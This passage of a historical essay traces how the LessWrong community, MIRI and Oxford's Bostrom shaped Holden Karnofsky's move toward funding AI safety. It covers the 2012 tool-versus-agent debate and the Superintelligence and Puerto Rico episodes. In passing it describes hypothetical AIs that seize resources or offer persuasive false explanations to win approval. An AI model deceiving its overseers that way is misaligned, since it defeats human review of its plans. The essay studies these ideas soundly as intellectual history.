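Tallinn replied that someone could easily attach a simple "master" program to Karnofsky's imagined machine that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and carried out the answer. The program might, for example, query it for which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Tallinn also suspected that prediction itself could do harm if the machine seized extra resources to answer a hard question. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, mainly because a greedy or malicious owner could use it to take over the world. But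 he did not think the institute's work would help, because such an owner would have no interest in research on friendliness.

At the end, Tallinn suggested that Karnofsky's position came down to being at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 percent. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. He thought they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science.

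During the exchange he also said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". People on LessWrong could try to persuade him, but they could hardly create that consensus by themselves.

### The critique of May 2012

The launch of GiveWell Labs in September 2011 made the institute eligible for a recommendation. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why he still wasn't recommending it in a post published only on LessWrong, where he believed everyone interested would see it. He had once thought his doubts might come from ignorance. After many discussions with the institute's supporters, and with non-supporters he considered well informed, he thought the doubts were highly relevant and that the institute had published no clear answer to them.

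Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built an AI with a "Friendly" utility function, a formula that scores outcomes roughly as humans would want, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He thought the chance of a catastrophe would still exceed 90 percent once someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes, and this plan allowed no test. He illustrated the danger with a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where experts keep finding errors in proofs that a system is secure.

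His second objection was that the institute ignored a safer way to build an AGI. Here he developed the idea from his emails with Tallinn into a distinction between tools and agents.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Calculate which action would score highest, given the data | The same |
| Second step | Show the action and its likely effects to a person | Carry out the action |
| Example | Google Maps suggesting a route | IBM's Watson answering questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |

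The same program can often run as a tool or as an agent. Watson becomes a tool if it lists its best candidate answers with their scores and leaves a person to choose. Karnofsky argued that practically all software could run as a tool, and that an AGI probably could too, provided its programmers could separate choosing an action from executing it. A tool has no goal of its own, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users. They could ask it to help with safety and examine its plans before anyone acted on them. The institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent and hoped to build a friendly one. Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work was far more likely to have no effect on the risk of extinction than to change it, but that any effect would be to increase the risk.

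Some people had told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would not stop to apply a theory of friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures to prevent the agents' launch.

Finally, he thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. It depended on a sudden jump to AGI, but specialized programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

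Other, more familiar objections were that AGI might be far off, less powerful than the institute supposed, or willing to bargain with people. Karnofsky wrote that if these had been the only problems, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment, so he wasn't rejecting the cause because it sounded like science fiction.

He was harsher about the organization. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about a fifth of that year's budget. It seemed to have few ways of telling whether it was succeeding, and its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training that had little obvious connection to its goals. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, enjoyed them, and disagreed with very little. But he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about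 basketball would show that their writer could play.

Karnofsky counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the institute because its claims were so large. He reasoned that if it argued them well, it should have been able to win over more impressive people. He had heard two well-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and got the impression that neither shared its specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

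Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging and noted that the institute's leaders did not rely on it either, as its representatives had told him in February 2011. He advised donors who were determined to reduce existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations for later grants, and wait for a better organization.

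He thanked Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna, among others, for reading a draft. Tuna, one of the two donors whose money later paid for Open Philanthropy's work on AI, had therefore seen a long, sceptical discussion of the subject by May 2012.

### What the institute conceded and what it disputed

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, also read a draft. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and very few peer-reviewed publications. He claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

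Another commenter argued that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that many of them had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He said that what had been missing was "general rationality", a quality the institute's supporters believed it had to an unusual degree. He added that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Karnofsky had interviewed the institute two months earlier, so his doubts at that time were close to those Muehlhauser soon had as an insider.

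Muehlhauser also accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. He defended the time it spent on LessWrong as a way to gather the donors and researchers it needed to start serious technical work.

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His main claim was that a tool sounds safe only as long as people describe it in ordinary English. Google Maps cannot check every possible route, so it uses shortcuts, and an AGI choosing among all possible actions would need far more of them. Its answers would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. It might report that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, and nobody would be able to check. If the designers programmed it to prefer plans that people found convincing or whose results they liked, false explanations might turn out to work best.

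Yudkowsky also denied that most software merely makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could approve. He argued that the institute had not been negligent in overlooking the tool, because I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and other prominent thinkers about AI had not proposed it either, so it was not an obvious solution. As for the 90 percent chance of catastrophe, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was very hard, but he wrote that human values are complicated without being infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 excellent experts would miss something.

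Karnofsky responded with a concrete proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal general AI. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would revise the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky missed the comment at the time. He later replied, pointing out that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own sensory input, so nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world or would be able to read its internal picture of that world.

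By the end of this exchange, the institute had answered the complaint that it had never discussed tools, but Yudkowsky had not shown that agents were just as safe. He had mainly argued that people would need years of specialized study to compare the two. That is a good reason to fund research on AI safety, but a weaker reason to fund the Singularity Institute, because Karnofsky also doubted that its staff were the right specialists. The institute had largely conceded the criticisms of its organization and endorsements, and could only promise to do better. The two sides had never disagreed about tiny probabilities.

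### Exposure and persuasion

How much credit LessWrong should get for Open Philanthropy's later decision depends partly on whether the community exposed Karnofsky to the question or persuaded him of an answer. People are exposed to a question when it reaches them in a form they have to think about, and persuaded when they accept an answer and are willing to act on it.

The community certainly exposed Karnofsky to its ideas. Its members kept asking GiveWell about the institute, and he read their essays, went to their conference and debated one of their main donors for six weeks. He took the name he used for the argument he rejected from Yudkowsky, and his interview notes cite the LessWrong page that explains it. Without the community, he would probably not have written these documents.

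Persuasion is harder to judge because a funder had to accept several things before giving money. Karnofsky accepted by 2010 that AI could be extremely dangerous, and since he knew the subject only through the two blogs and Vassar, it is reasonable to credit them with persuading him. In 2012 he still did not believe that anyone knew how to do useful work on the problem, or that the Singularity Institute was the group to do it, though the community had argued for both at length. Believing in the danger was not enough to produce a grant, since he did so for about five years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015.

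Anyone who thinks LessWrong caused the 2016 commitment has to show that it also helped supply what was missing in 2012. Those who think it made no difference need to explain who else would have raised the question with Karnofsky, and when.

GiveWell might well have reached AI without LessWrong's readers, by way of global catastrophic risks. By the time of the 2012 critique, these risks were already on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, and a researcher surveying them would have come across Bostrom's papers and Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Karnofsky also preferred this broader category. In a conversation recorded in January 2014 (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks rather than existential risks. But GiveWell probably wouldn't have reached AI this way by 2010, and Karnofsky would have started without several years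 of arguing about it. His interest in global catastrophes may also have owed something to the people who kept bringing up existential risk.

### Whether LessWrong held the cause back

Association with LessWrong could also have slowed Karnofsky down. The institute's supporters raised the problem with him and proposed the institute for funding at the same time, so he spent much of 2011 and 2012 assessing a weak organization. He found its claims to superior rationality unconvincing and thought withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. A respected computer science department with the same concern would have had the publications and prestige he was asking for.

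FHI's arguments might still have failed to persuade Karnofsky, however. In his 2012 critique he discussed a paper on question-answering AI by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all of FHI at Oxford, and objected that they too seemed to assume the machine would be an agent. He had made the same objection to the Singularity Institute. This is only one paper, but it suggests that he was judging the argument as well as the people who made it.

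Karnofsky also does not seem to have disliked the community. He praised its members' wish to help the world and their willingness to hear criticism. They appear to have respected him too, since LessWrong's users gave his critique 323 points and Yudkowsky's reply 152.

The dates also limit how much delay LessWrong could have caused. Until September 2011 the institute was outside GiveWell's scope, whatever Karnofsky thought of its supporters. His team began its first investigation of AI risk in January 2014, so a bad impression of the institute could have postponed it by 28 months at most. GiveWell Labs was also new during those months and had many other causes to examine.

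## Karnofsky's own account of why he changed his mind

Karnofsky's September 2016 document is the fullest first-person evidence about Open Philanthropy's decision. In it he described how, since 2007, he had come to take AI risk much more seriously, think better of effective altruists, and put more faith in speculative, long-term projects.

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' judgment, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016). He called his own shift from skeptic to advocate "a major factor" in the organization's work on AI. If some event was necessary to change his mind, it was probably also necessary for Open Philanthropy's commitment in 2016.

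### Why silence counted against the argument

The people Karnofsky met in 2007, including Vassar and Shulman, told him about Yudkowsky's views on AI. They also referred him to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". "Astronomical Waste" argues that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should make reducing existential risk their top priority. So even the argument that came from Oxford first reached Karnofsky through people around Overcoming Bias.

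He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more serious attention. But he did not trust his own judgment of MIRI's ideas, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them.

Karnofsky later recalled in the document for Open Philanthropy that he had assumed more important topics were more likely to have a community of experts with recognizable credentials. If those experts were not endorsing MIRI's claims, he reasoned, they probably had strong arguments against them and were not bothering to engage. By 2012 he thought his distinction between tools and agents was the argument they had left unstated, partly because friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

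Most people reason this way when they ignore a stranger's new theory of physics. But experts are also silent about claims they have never considered. Suppose Karnofsky had thought it equally likely that AI researchers had refuted MIRI's argument and that they had never considered it. If they would almost certainly have kept quiet in either case, their silence should have left him at 50-50. To learn more, he had to see how they responded once the argument became hard to ignore.

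His interpretation began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He got the impression from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In January 2014 his team began its first investigation and talked to a few AI researchers. By June he was asking whether people in the field were inactive because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or whether they were neglecting something useful. He guessed that they were neglecting something useful, and wrote that if so, he hoped to make the cause a priority.

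*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky was therefore already leaning toward AI before the event to which he later gave the most credit.

### A familiar argument gets a hearing

Karnofsky called the publication of Bostrom's book and the general reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on the question of the missing experts. The book got a lot of favorable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which makes it unlikely that those colleagues had refuted them years before.

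The criticism also helped change Karnofsky's mind, because he did not find it compelling and saw no AI researcher use anything like his argument about tools. If that argument had been the unstated reason for the experts' silence, one of them should have raised it in response to a widely discussed book.

All this surprised him. When he skimmed the book before its release, he had found its message "very similar" to the arguments MIRI had been making without much success, though Bostrom put them more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it.

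These two remarks support different answers about how much LessWrong mattered. If the message was so similar, Karnofsky had known the main ideas for years from Yudkowsky and the people around him. That favors crediting the community with the content, regardless of how much Bostrom himself drew on Yudkowsky. But Karnofsky changed his mind only when he saw how other people received those ideas, and MIRI had failed to get that reception for them.

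Karnofsky mentioned clearer writing as a reason Bostrom succeeded where MIRI had not. Bostrom's standing as an Oxford professor probably helped too, as did the timing, since excitement about deep learning was growing and the same book might have been ignored in 2009. None of these advantages came from having a large readership on LessWrong.

It is harder to say whether the reception would have moved Karnofsky so much if he had never met the community. He had spent years wondering why the experts were silent, and he had made a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong. A funder new to the subject might have seen only a successful book. But a newcomer would not have had a bad impression of MIRI to overcome. Global catastrophic risks were already on Karnofsky's agenda, so he could have started by reading a much-discussed Oxford book in the summer of 2014. That would have delayed his investigation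 by at least six months, which could have pushed the big commitment back to 2017 but would hardly have ruled it out.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit, was planning a conference on AI. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, attended for Open Philanthropy. The conference was held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists present. FLI's *2015 a year in review* puts attendance at about 80 and claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference.

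The scientific organizing committee had the kind of credentials Karnofsky had been looking for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members, including Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Karnofsky could not have learned what such people thought from a meeting organized by LessWrong's users alone.

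The conference's funding came from people and groups closer to LessWrong. Its listed supporters were Jaan Tallinn, FLI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Tallinn was a founder of both organizations, as CSER noted when FLI launched in May 2014. He had failed to persuade Karnofsky by email in 2011, but the conference he helped pay for did persuade him.

FLI had mixed origins. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, told AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, that he, Tegmark and a few others had started thinking about the long-term future and transformative technologies, and decided to set up a nonprofit to help steer them. He did not mention LessWrong, but a short introduction to an interview is unlikely to list every influence. Another founder, Viktoriya Krakovna, was advertising a LessWrong meetup in Boston in June 2014. That year she also told LessWrong's readers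 about FLI, described its brainstorming meetings as a mix of local scientists, researchers and rationalists, and asked for ideas, volunteers and donations. Muehlhauser recalled in reply that Tegmark had visited MIRI during a book tour and asked how he could help with existential risk.

Krakovna and Tegmark were among the conference's local organizers. Yudkowsky sat on the panel about a possible "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway improvement in AI, after talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Muehlhauser and Nate Soares of MIRI also attended, as did Vassar.

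Shortly afterwards, FLI published an open letter on research priorities for AI. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the letter and its attached research agenda reflected many of the attendees' views. By March 2015, Open Philanthropy had called the conference "a major update". The letter had made it fairly clear to its staff that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. After the letter came out, Musk committed $10 million to fund such research.

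Karnofsky took the letter and the reports from the conference as evidence that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments had been wrong. He did not treat the letter as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*, because the letter's wording was too broad. His conclusion was more modest, but it still relied on a sympathetic sample. Researchers who accept an invitation to discuss AI's dangers, from hosts who worry about existential risk, are more likely than their colleagues to take the subject seriously.

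Karnofsky's team stopped its own inquiry to wait for this conference, which people from the community helped to fund and organize. Without the community, Tegmark and Russell might have brought researchers together anyway, but probably not by January 2015. With no conference to wait for, though, the team would have had no reason to pause and could have gone on interviewing AI researchers. Losing the conference would more likely have slowed Karnofsky down than stopped him.

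### What happened to the idea of expertise

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the value alignment problem posed a real risk. He also concluded that he had been waiting for the verdict of experts in a field that did not exist, because no academic discipline had AI risk as its subject. The problem combined technical and social questions, had little to do with anyone's near-term work, and did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. A successful machine learning researcher might never have had the time or inclination to think about it.

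Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these questions than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI, a reversal of his 2012 position. The document's strongest support for LessWrong's defenders is his statement that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists, by whom he largely meant this circle.

Karnofsky credited the community for what it did, but somebody else might have done the same work without it. He also named Bostrom alongside MIRI. If Bostrom could have done his share of the thinking on his own, a funder looking for the best-informed people in 2015 would still have found one of them at Oxford.

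### The other things that moved him

Karnofsky also gave several smaller reasons, some of which have little to do with LessWrong. He learned more about machine learning, especially deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect, whereas he had guessed that programmers would generally be able to see what an AI was doing. He had always admitted he could be wrong on both points, but had thought it unlikely.

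Karnofsky had apparently not yet changed his mind in October 2013, when he met with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Steinhardt and Amodei. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014), he still expected advanced "tool-style" AI to help people solve the hardest safety problems later on. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to look inside a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky replied that such programs are often opaque at first, and that researchers later make them only partly transparent.

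Karnofsky moved toward Yudkowsky's position on transparency. He credited this change to progress in machine learning, and the order of events supports him, because he had already heard Yudkowsky's arguments when he disagreed with them. Other people could have taught him about deep learning, but the debate with MIRI may have helped him see why it mattered.

Karnofsky listed MIRI's improvement among the lesser reasons he changed his mind. He was still exasperated with the organization in 2013, and he opened the October meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, by explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Muehlhauser told them that MIRI now concentrated on technical research because other groups had taken over the rationality training, community building and strategy work. This partly answered Karnofsky's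 2012 complaint that MIRI lacked focus. Without the LessWrong community, though, he would have had no such complaint, because few people would have been asking him to fund MIRI.

Karnofsky's growing trust in effective altruists is the factor most clearly tied to the community. He had enjoyed its style of argument from the start, especially the habit of reasoning as explicitly as possible, but suspected that this led him to give too much weight to people who "speak my language" and accomplish little. He tried to become more like people with solid achievements. By 2016 he had spent more time with both groups and no longer thought that conventionally successful people had better ideas about the questions Open Philanthropy cared about. He singled out Shulman as broadly knowledgeable and as critical a reader of the literature as GiveWell.

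He was also impressed that Open Philanthropy's research had led it to several causes that effective altruists already favored, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. The agreement on global catastrophic risks is weaker evidence because the research was not independent: the people involved in it overlapped with the people they ended up agreeing with. Shulman was advising Karnofsky's team by September 2013, when Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded his list of groups working on existential risk, including FHI, CSER and MIRI. In October 2014, Open Philanthropy announced that Nick Beckstead, then at FHI, was investigating further catastrophic risks on contract and would join the staff in December.

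Karnofsky also acknowledged that his changes of view had influenced one another. He thought better of effective altruists partly because they had spotted AI risk early, and then gave the case for AI risk more credit partly because he thought better of them. His trust in the community and his belief in the cause were therefore not independent reasons for the 2016 decision.

Of the influences on Karnofsky, his reading of history depended least on the other people in this story, since any curious philanthropist could have read the same books. He had once thought that projects rarely succeed without feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. Early on, GiveWell Labs looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and Karnofsky found that many had gone roughly as their founders planned, with less feedback than he expected. He was also struck by how often Jeremy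 Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used simple logic to reach conclusions that repelled his contemporaries but look right today. After that he was more willing to fund work on a distant danger that nobody could yet test.

Finally, during 2015 he came to expect transformative AI much sooner than before. He said this made a cause he already took seriously more appealing, so it helps explain the size of the commitment more than his first change of mind.

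### The factors in three histories without LessWrong

The table gives a judgment of whether each factor would still have pushed Karnofsky toward AI risk in each of the three counterfactual histories.

| Factor | Without the website | Without the community | Without Yudkowsky's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with Vassar and Shulman in 2007 | Yes, they came first | Less likely | Unlikely in the same form |
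| Talks with AI researchers from 2013 | Yes | Yes, but with less reason to ask about AI risk | Yes, but with less reason to ask about AI risk |
| Reception of *Superintelligence* | Probably | Probably, if Bostrom still wrote the book | Uncertain |
| Stuart Russell's agreement | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |
| Puerto Rico conference | Probably | Doubtful by January 2015 | Unlikely by January 2015 |
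| Deep learning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps later |
| MIRI's improvement | Probably | Not needed | Not needed |
| Trust in effective altruists | Weaker | Much weaker, and mainly in the Oxford group | Much weaker, and mainly in the Oxford group |
| History of philanthropy and science | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expecting transformative AI sooner | Probably | Probably, with different advisers | Uncertain |

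Without the website, almost all the influences on Karnofsky would remain, because the forum's contribution by 2013 was small compared with that of the ties that came before it. It is harder to say what would remain without the community. The factors most likely to remain, progress in machine learning and Karnofsky's reading of history, made him more receptive, but he ranked them below the discovery that experts had no secret refutation of the case for AI risk. He learned this mainly from the reaction to a book and from a conference. The conference had clear links to the community. The book was written at Oxford, and its place in the table depends on how much of it its author could have written without Yudkowsky.

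In the third history, progress in machine learning gets a "perhaps later" because rationalist ideas may have played some part in the founding of DeepMind. Even if they did, this would matter little to the overall progress of deep learning, since many other laboratories contributed to it.

### How far to trust his account

People who explain their past decisions tend to make them sound more orderly than they were, and Karnofsky was explaining his in public as the head of a foundation. In the same document, he announced that Open Philanthropy now wanted to make grants to help the effective altruism community grow, which gave him a reason to credit that community with an early insight about AI. But he also had a reason to say that he was persuaded by new evidence rather than by his friends.

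He raised the second problem himself. He thought changes in his social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one", and disclosed that he shared a house with Beckstead, who had much stronger ties to the community and exposed him to some of its members' views. His other housemates, whom he did not name, were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved. Outside the house he had little social contact with effective altruists, though he worked with many.

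"Relatively minor" may be an understatement. Beckstead had been pressing Karnofsky about existential risk since the 2010 comments, and by 2016 he was Karnofsky's housemate and the colleague in charge of the new grants. It is hard for people to judge how much a housemate has influenced them. But Beckstead came to Open Philanthropy from FHI, so his influence is at least as much evidence of Oxford's role as of LessWrong's, and it does not by itself show that the rationalists were needed.

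Karnofsky also asked whether he had resisted for bad reasons, such as stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people. It did not feel that way to him, but he knew of no good way to check. He described his change of mind as gradual and driven mostly by new observations.

His account can be partly checked against his conversations from 2013 and 2014, when he could not yet know what he would later conclude. On 16 January 2014 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, and MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary he wrote and passages he chose. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," he answered. He called existential risks "a great opportunity" with far too little funding, and said that putting some resources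 into them was a possibility.

This was six months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book's reception cannot explain why he wanted to fund work on catastrophic risks. At most it explains why he came to rate AI so highly among them, since he told Yudkowsky in the same conversation that the two of them disagreed about AI.

He disliked the way people had been arguing with him. They would tell him that existential risk was clearly the most important thing and cite "Astronomical Waste", which did not address whether anyone was already dealing with the problem. He joked that he had become known as "Mr. X-Risk Troll" for objecting. Yudkowsky endorsed the objection and suggested they might issue a joint statement. Both men thought their whole disagreement might stem from how they pictured the development of AI.

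This agrees well with the later document. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the problem was truly neglected, and in June he was still trying to find out why AI researchers were doing so little. His later account fits less well where it cites this conversation as one that had shown him that key people did not rely on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, because he had already noted in 2012 that the institute's leaders rejected such arguments. The meeting may have made him surer of this.

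Karnofsky's public silence before 2014 is a poor guide to his opinions. Muehlhauser admitted at the start of the January meeting that he had guessed wrong about Karnofsky's views the last time, according to the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues. Karnofsky conceded in emails over the following weeks that GiveWell had been rather "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future. He said he had found his views hard to put into words and had not been protecting GiveWell's image. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited these emails into a dialogue. Karnofsky's interest in these risks may therefore have grown earlier and more steadily than his published writing suggests.

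The March 2015 update also confirms that the conference had a large effect, in almost the words Karnofsky used a year and a half later. But it ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Open Philanthropy was unsure what would be left to fund after Musk's gift. By then Karnofsky accepted the danger, but he was not yet giving AI more of his staff's time than any other cause. The book and the conference accounted for most of his change of mind, and the rest depended on what his team learned about grants and timelines over the following year.

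In 2018 he emphasized different influences. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Open Philanthropy had chosen its causes through research and also, "frankly, through our hiring", and that whether it could find the right person had shaped many of those choices (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* (2018) records an interview with MacAskill that summer at a conference for effective altruists, where Karnofsky said that members of the community had affected "our cause prioritization, a lot". He may have said this partly out of politeness, since he was speaking to the people he was crediting. But he had little reason to volunteer the remark about hiring, which makes Open Philanthropy's choices sound less like the result of research alone.

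If the supply of suitable people helped decide what Open Philanthropy funded, then the 2016 commitment required Karnofsky to be persuaded and to have colleagues, advisers and grantees who already knew the subject. Beckstead came from FHI, as did Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy hired in 2015 to survey the field of AI risk. Even if Bostrom's book alone had convinced Karnofsky, he would still have depended on whether Oxford could have trained such people without LessWrong.

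## Texts and careers: how far Oxford depended on LessWrong

Bostrom's institute in Oxford supplied the book that did most to change Karnofsky's mind and some of the people Open Philanthropy hired. How well the institute could have replaced LessWrong depends on how much of its case for AI risk came from Yudkowsky.

Publications show fairly well who wrote what first, but they show less reliably who influenced whom, because people cite their friends out of courtesy and forget where they picked up an idea.

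### Bostrom's papers up to 2003

Bostrom was writing about superintelligence three years before Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of FHI by one of its first researchers, Bostrom estimated in a 1997 paper that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would be available between 2004 and 2024.

That paper was mainly about timing. Bostrom turned to the dangers in "Existential Risks" (2002), where he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the things that could wipe out humanity, along with nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. In his example, a simple case of the value alignment problem, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. For further analysis, he referred readers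 to a text on friendly AI that Yudkowsky had put online in 2001.

So Bostrom was citing Yudkowsky on this problem seven years before LessWrong opened. The citation rules out treating the two men as independent discoverers, at least where the goals of machines are concerned, though it doesn't prove that Bostrom learned about the problem from Yudkowsky.

Bostrom argued the moral half of the case in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), starting from the harm of delay. A civilization that spread to other stars could support vastly more people than Earth can, so every year of waiting means a loss of lives that would have been worth living. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Bostrom's remark that the scale of this loss "boggles the mind".

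This sounds like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose that the future civilization would last a billion years and that each of those years would be equally valuable. Starting a year late then costs one billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1 percent of the total in expectation:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

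Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should accept a 10-million-year delay in progress to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, which is roughly the figure Bostrom gave. Since nobody can realistically delay or speed up progress by more than a few decades, almost any reduction in the risk is worth more to such a person than almost any gain in speed.

The result depends on counting people who will exist only if things go well. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people already alive would also want fast progress, since those people might otherwise die before they could enjoy it. A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value under many theories of value, not only utilitarian ones.

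An Oxford philosopher had argued that extinction would be uniquely bad before any of the mailing lists existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would destroy the whole of humanity's future. Bostrom knew Parfit and was lodging in his house by 2006. Oxford philosophers hardly needed to get this idea from Yudkowsky.

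But the argument in "Astronomical Waste" applies just as well to asteroids or engineered viruses as to AI. A reader who accepts it still needs separate reasons to think that AI is coming and that it will be hard to control, and Yudkowsky had worked mostly on why control would be hard.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky took from each other

Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Yudkowsky "often corresponded with Bostrom" on the Extropians mailing list, but says little about what they wrote to each other. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. He changed his mind around the time Bostrom was working on "Existential Risks". From the dates alone, one could argue that Bostrom helped make Yudkowsky afraid of AI about as easily as that Yudkowsky helped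 make Bostrom afraid of it.

Later publications by Yudkowsky and Bostrom suggest a rough division of labor. Yudkowsky used Bostrom's concept of existential risk to explain why AI mattered, while Bostrom relied on Yudkowsky for the detailed analysis of how a machine's goals could go wrong. In a survey of humanity's prospects, Bostrom (2009) cited Yudkowsky for the claim that superintelligent machines could decide whether humanity has a future. In the previous sentence, on nanotechnology, he had cited Eric Drexler, the engineer who made that subject famous. Bostrom seems to have regarded each man as the person to read on his own technology.

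Bostrom also gave Yudkowsky a respectable place to publish and speak, which was valuable to someone who had no degree and wrote mostly for the internet. FHI put him on the program of its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and the accompanying book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, included two chapters by him, one on AI and one on the biases that distort people's judgment of large risks. By 2011 the two men had a joint chapter in draft for a Cambridge handbook. The chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), covers near-term problems, how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, and the moral status of machines.

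Oxford also contributed to LessWrong. FHI helped to launch Overcoming Bias, which Sandberg calls a "seed" for the later forum, so FHI deserves a little of the credit for any concern about AI that LessWrong spread.

Even so, AI was not FHI's main focus in its early years, and Oxford did comparatively little work on AI risk until about 2010. Apart from Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers, and a large project funded by the European Union paid them to study the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one of several topics at the 2008 conference. Sandberg writes that members of the institute had discussed the danger of AI for years and that it was among the risks that worried them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

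### The debts of *Superintelligence*

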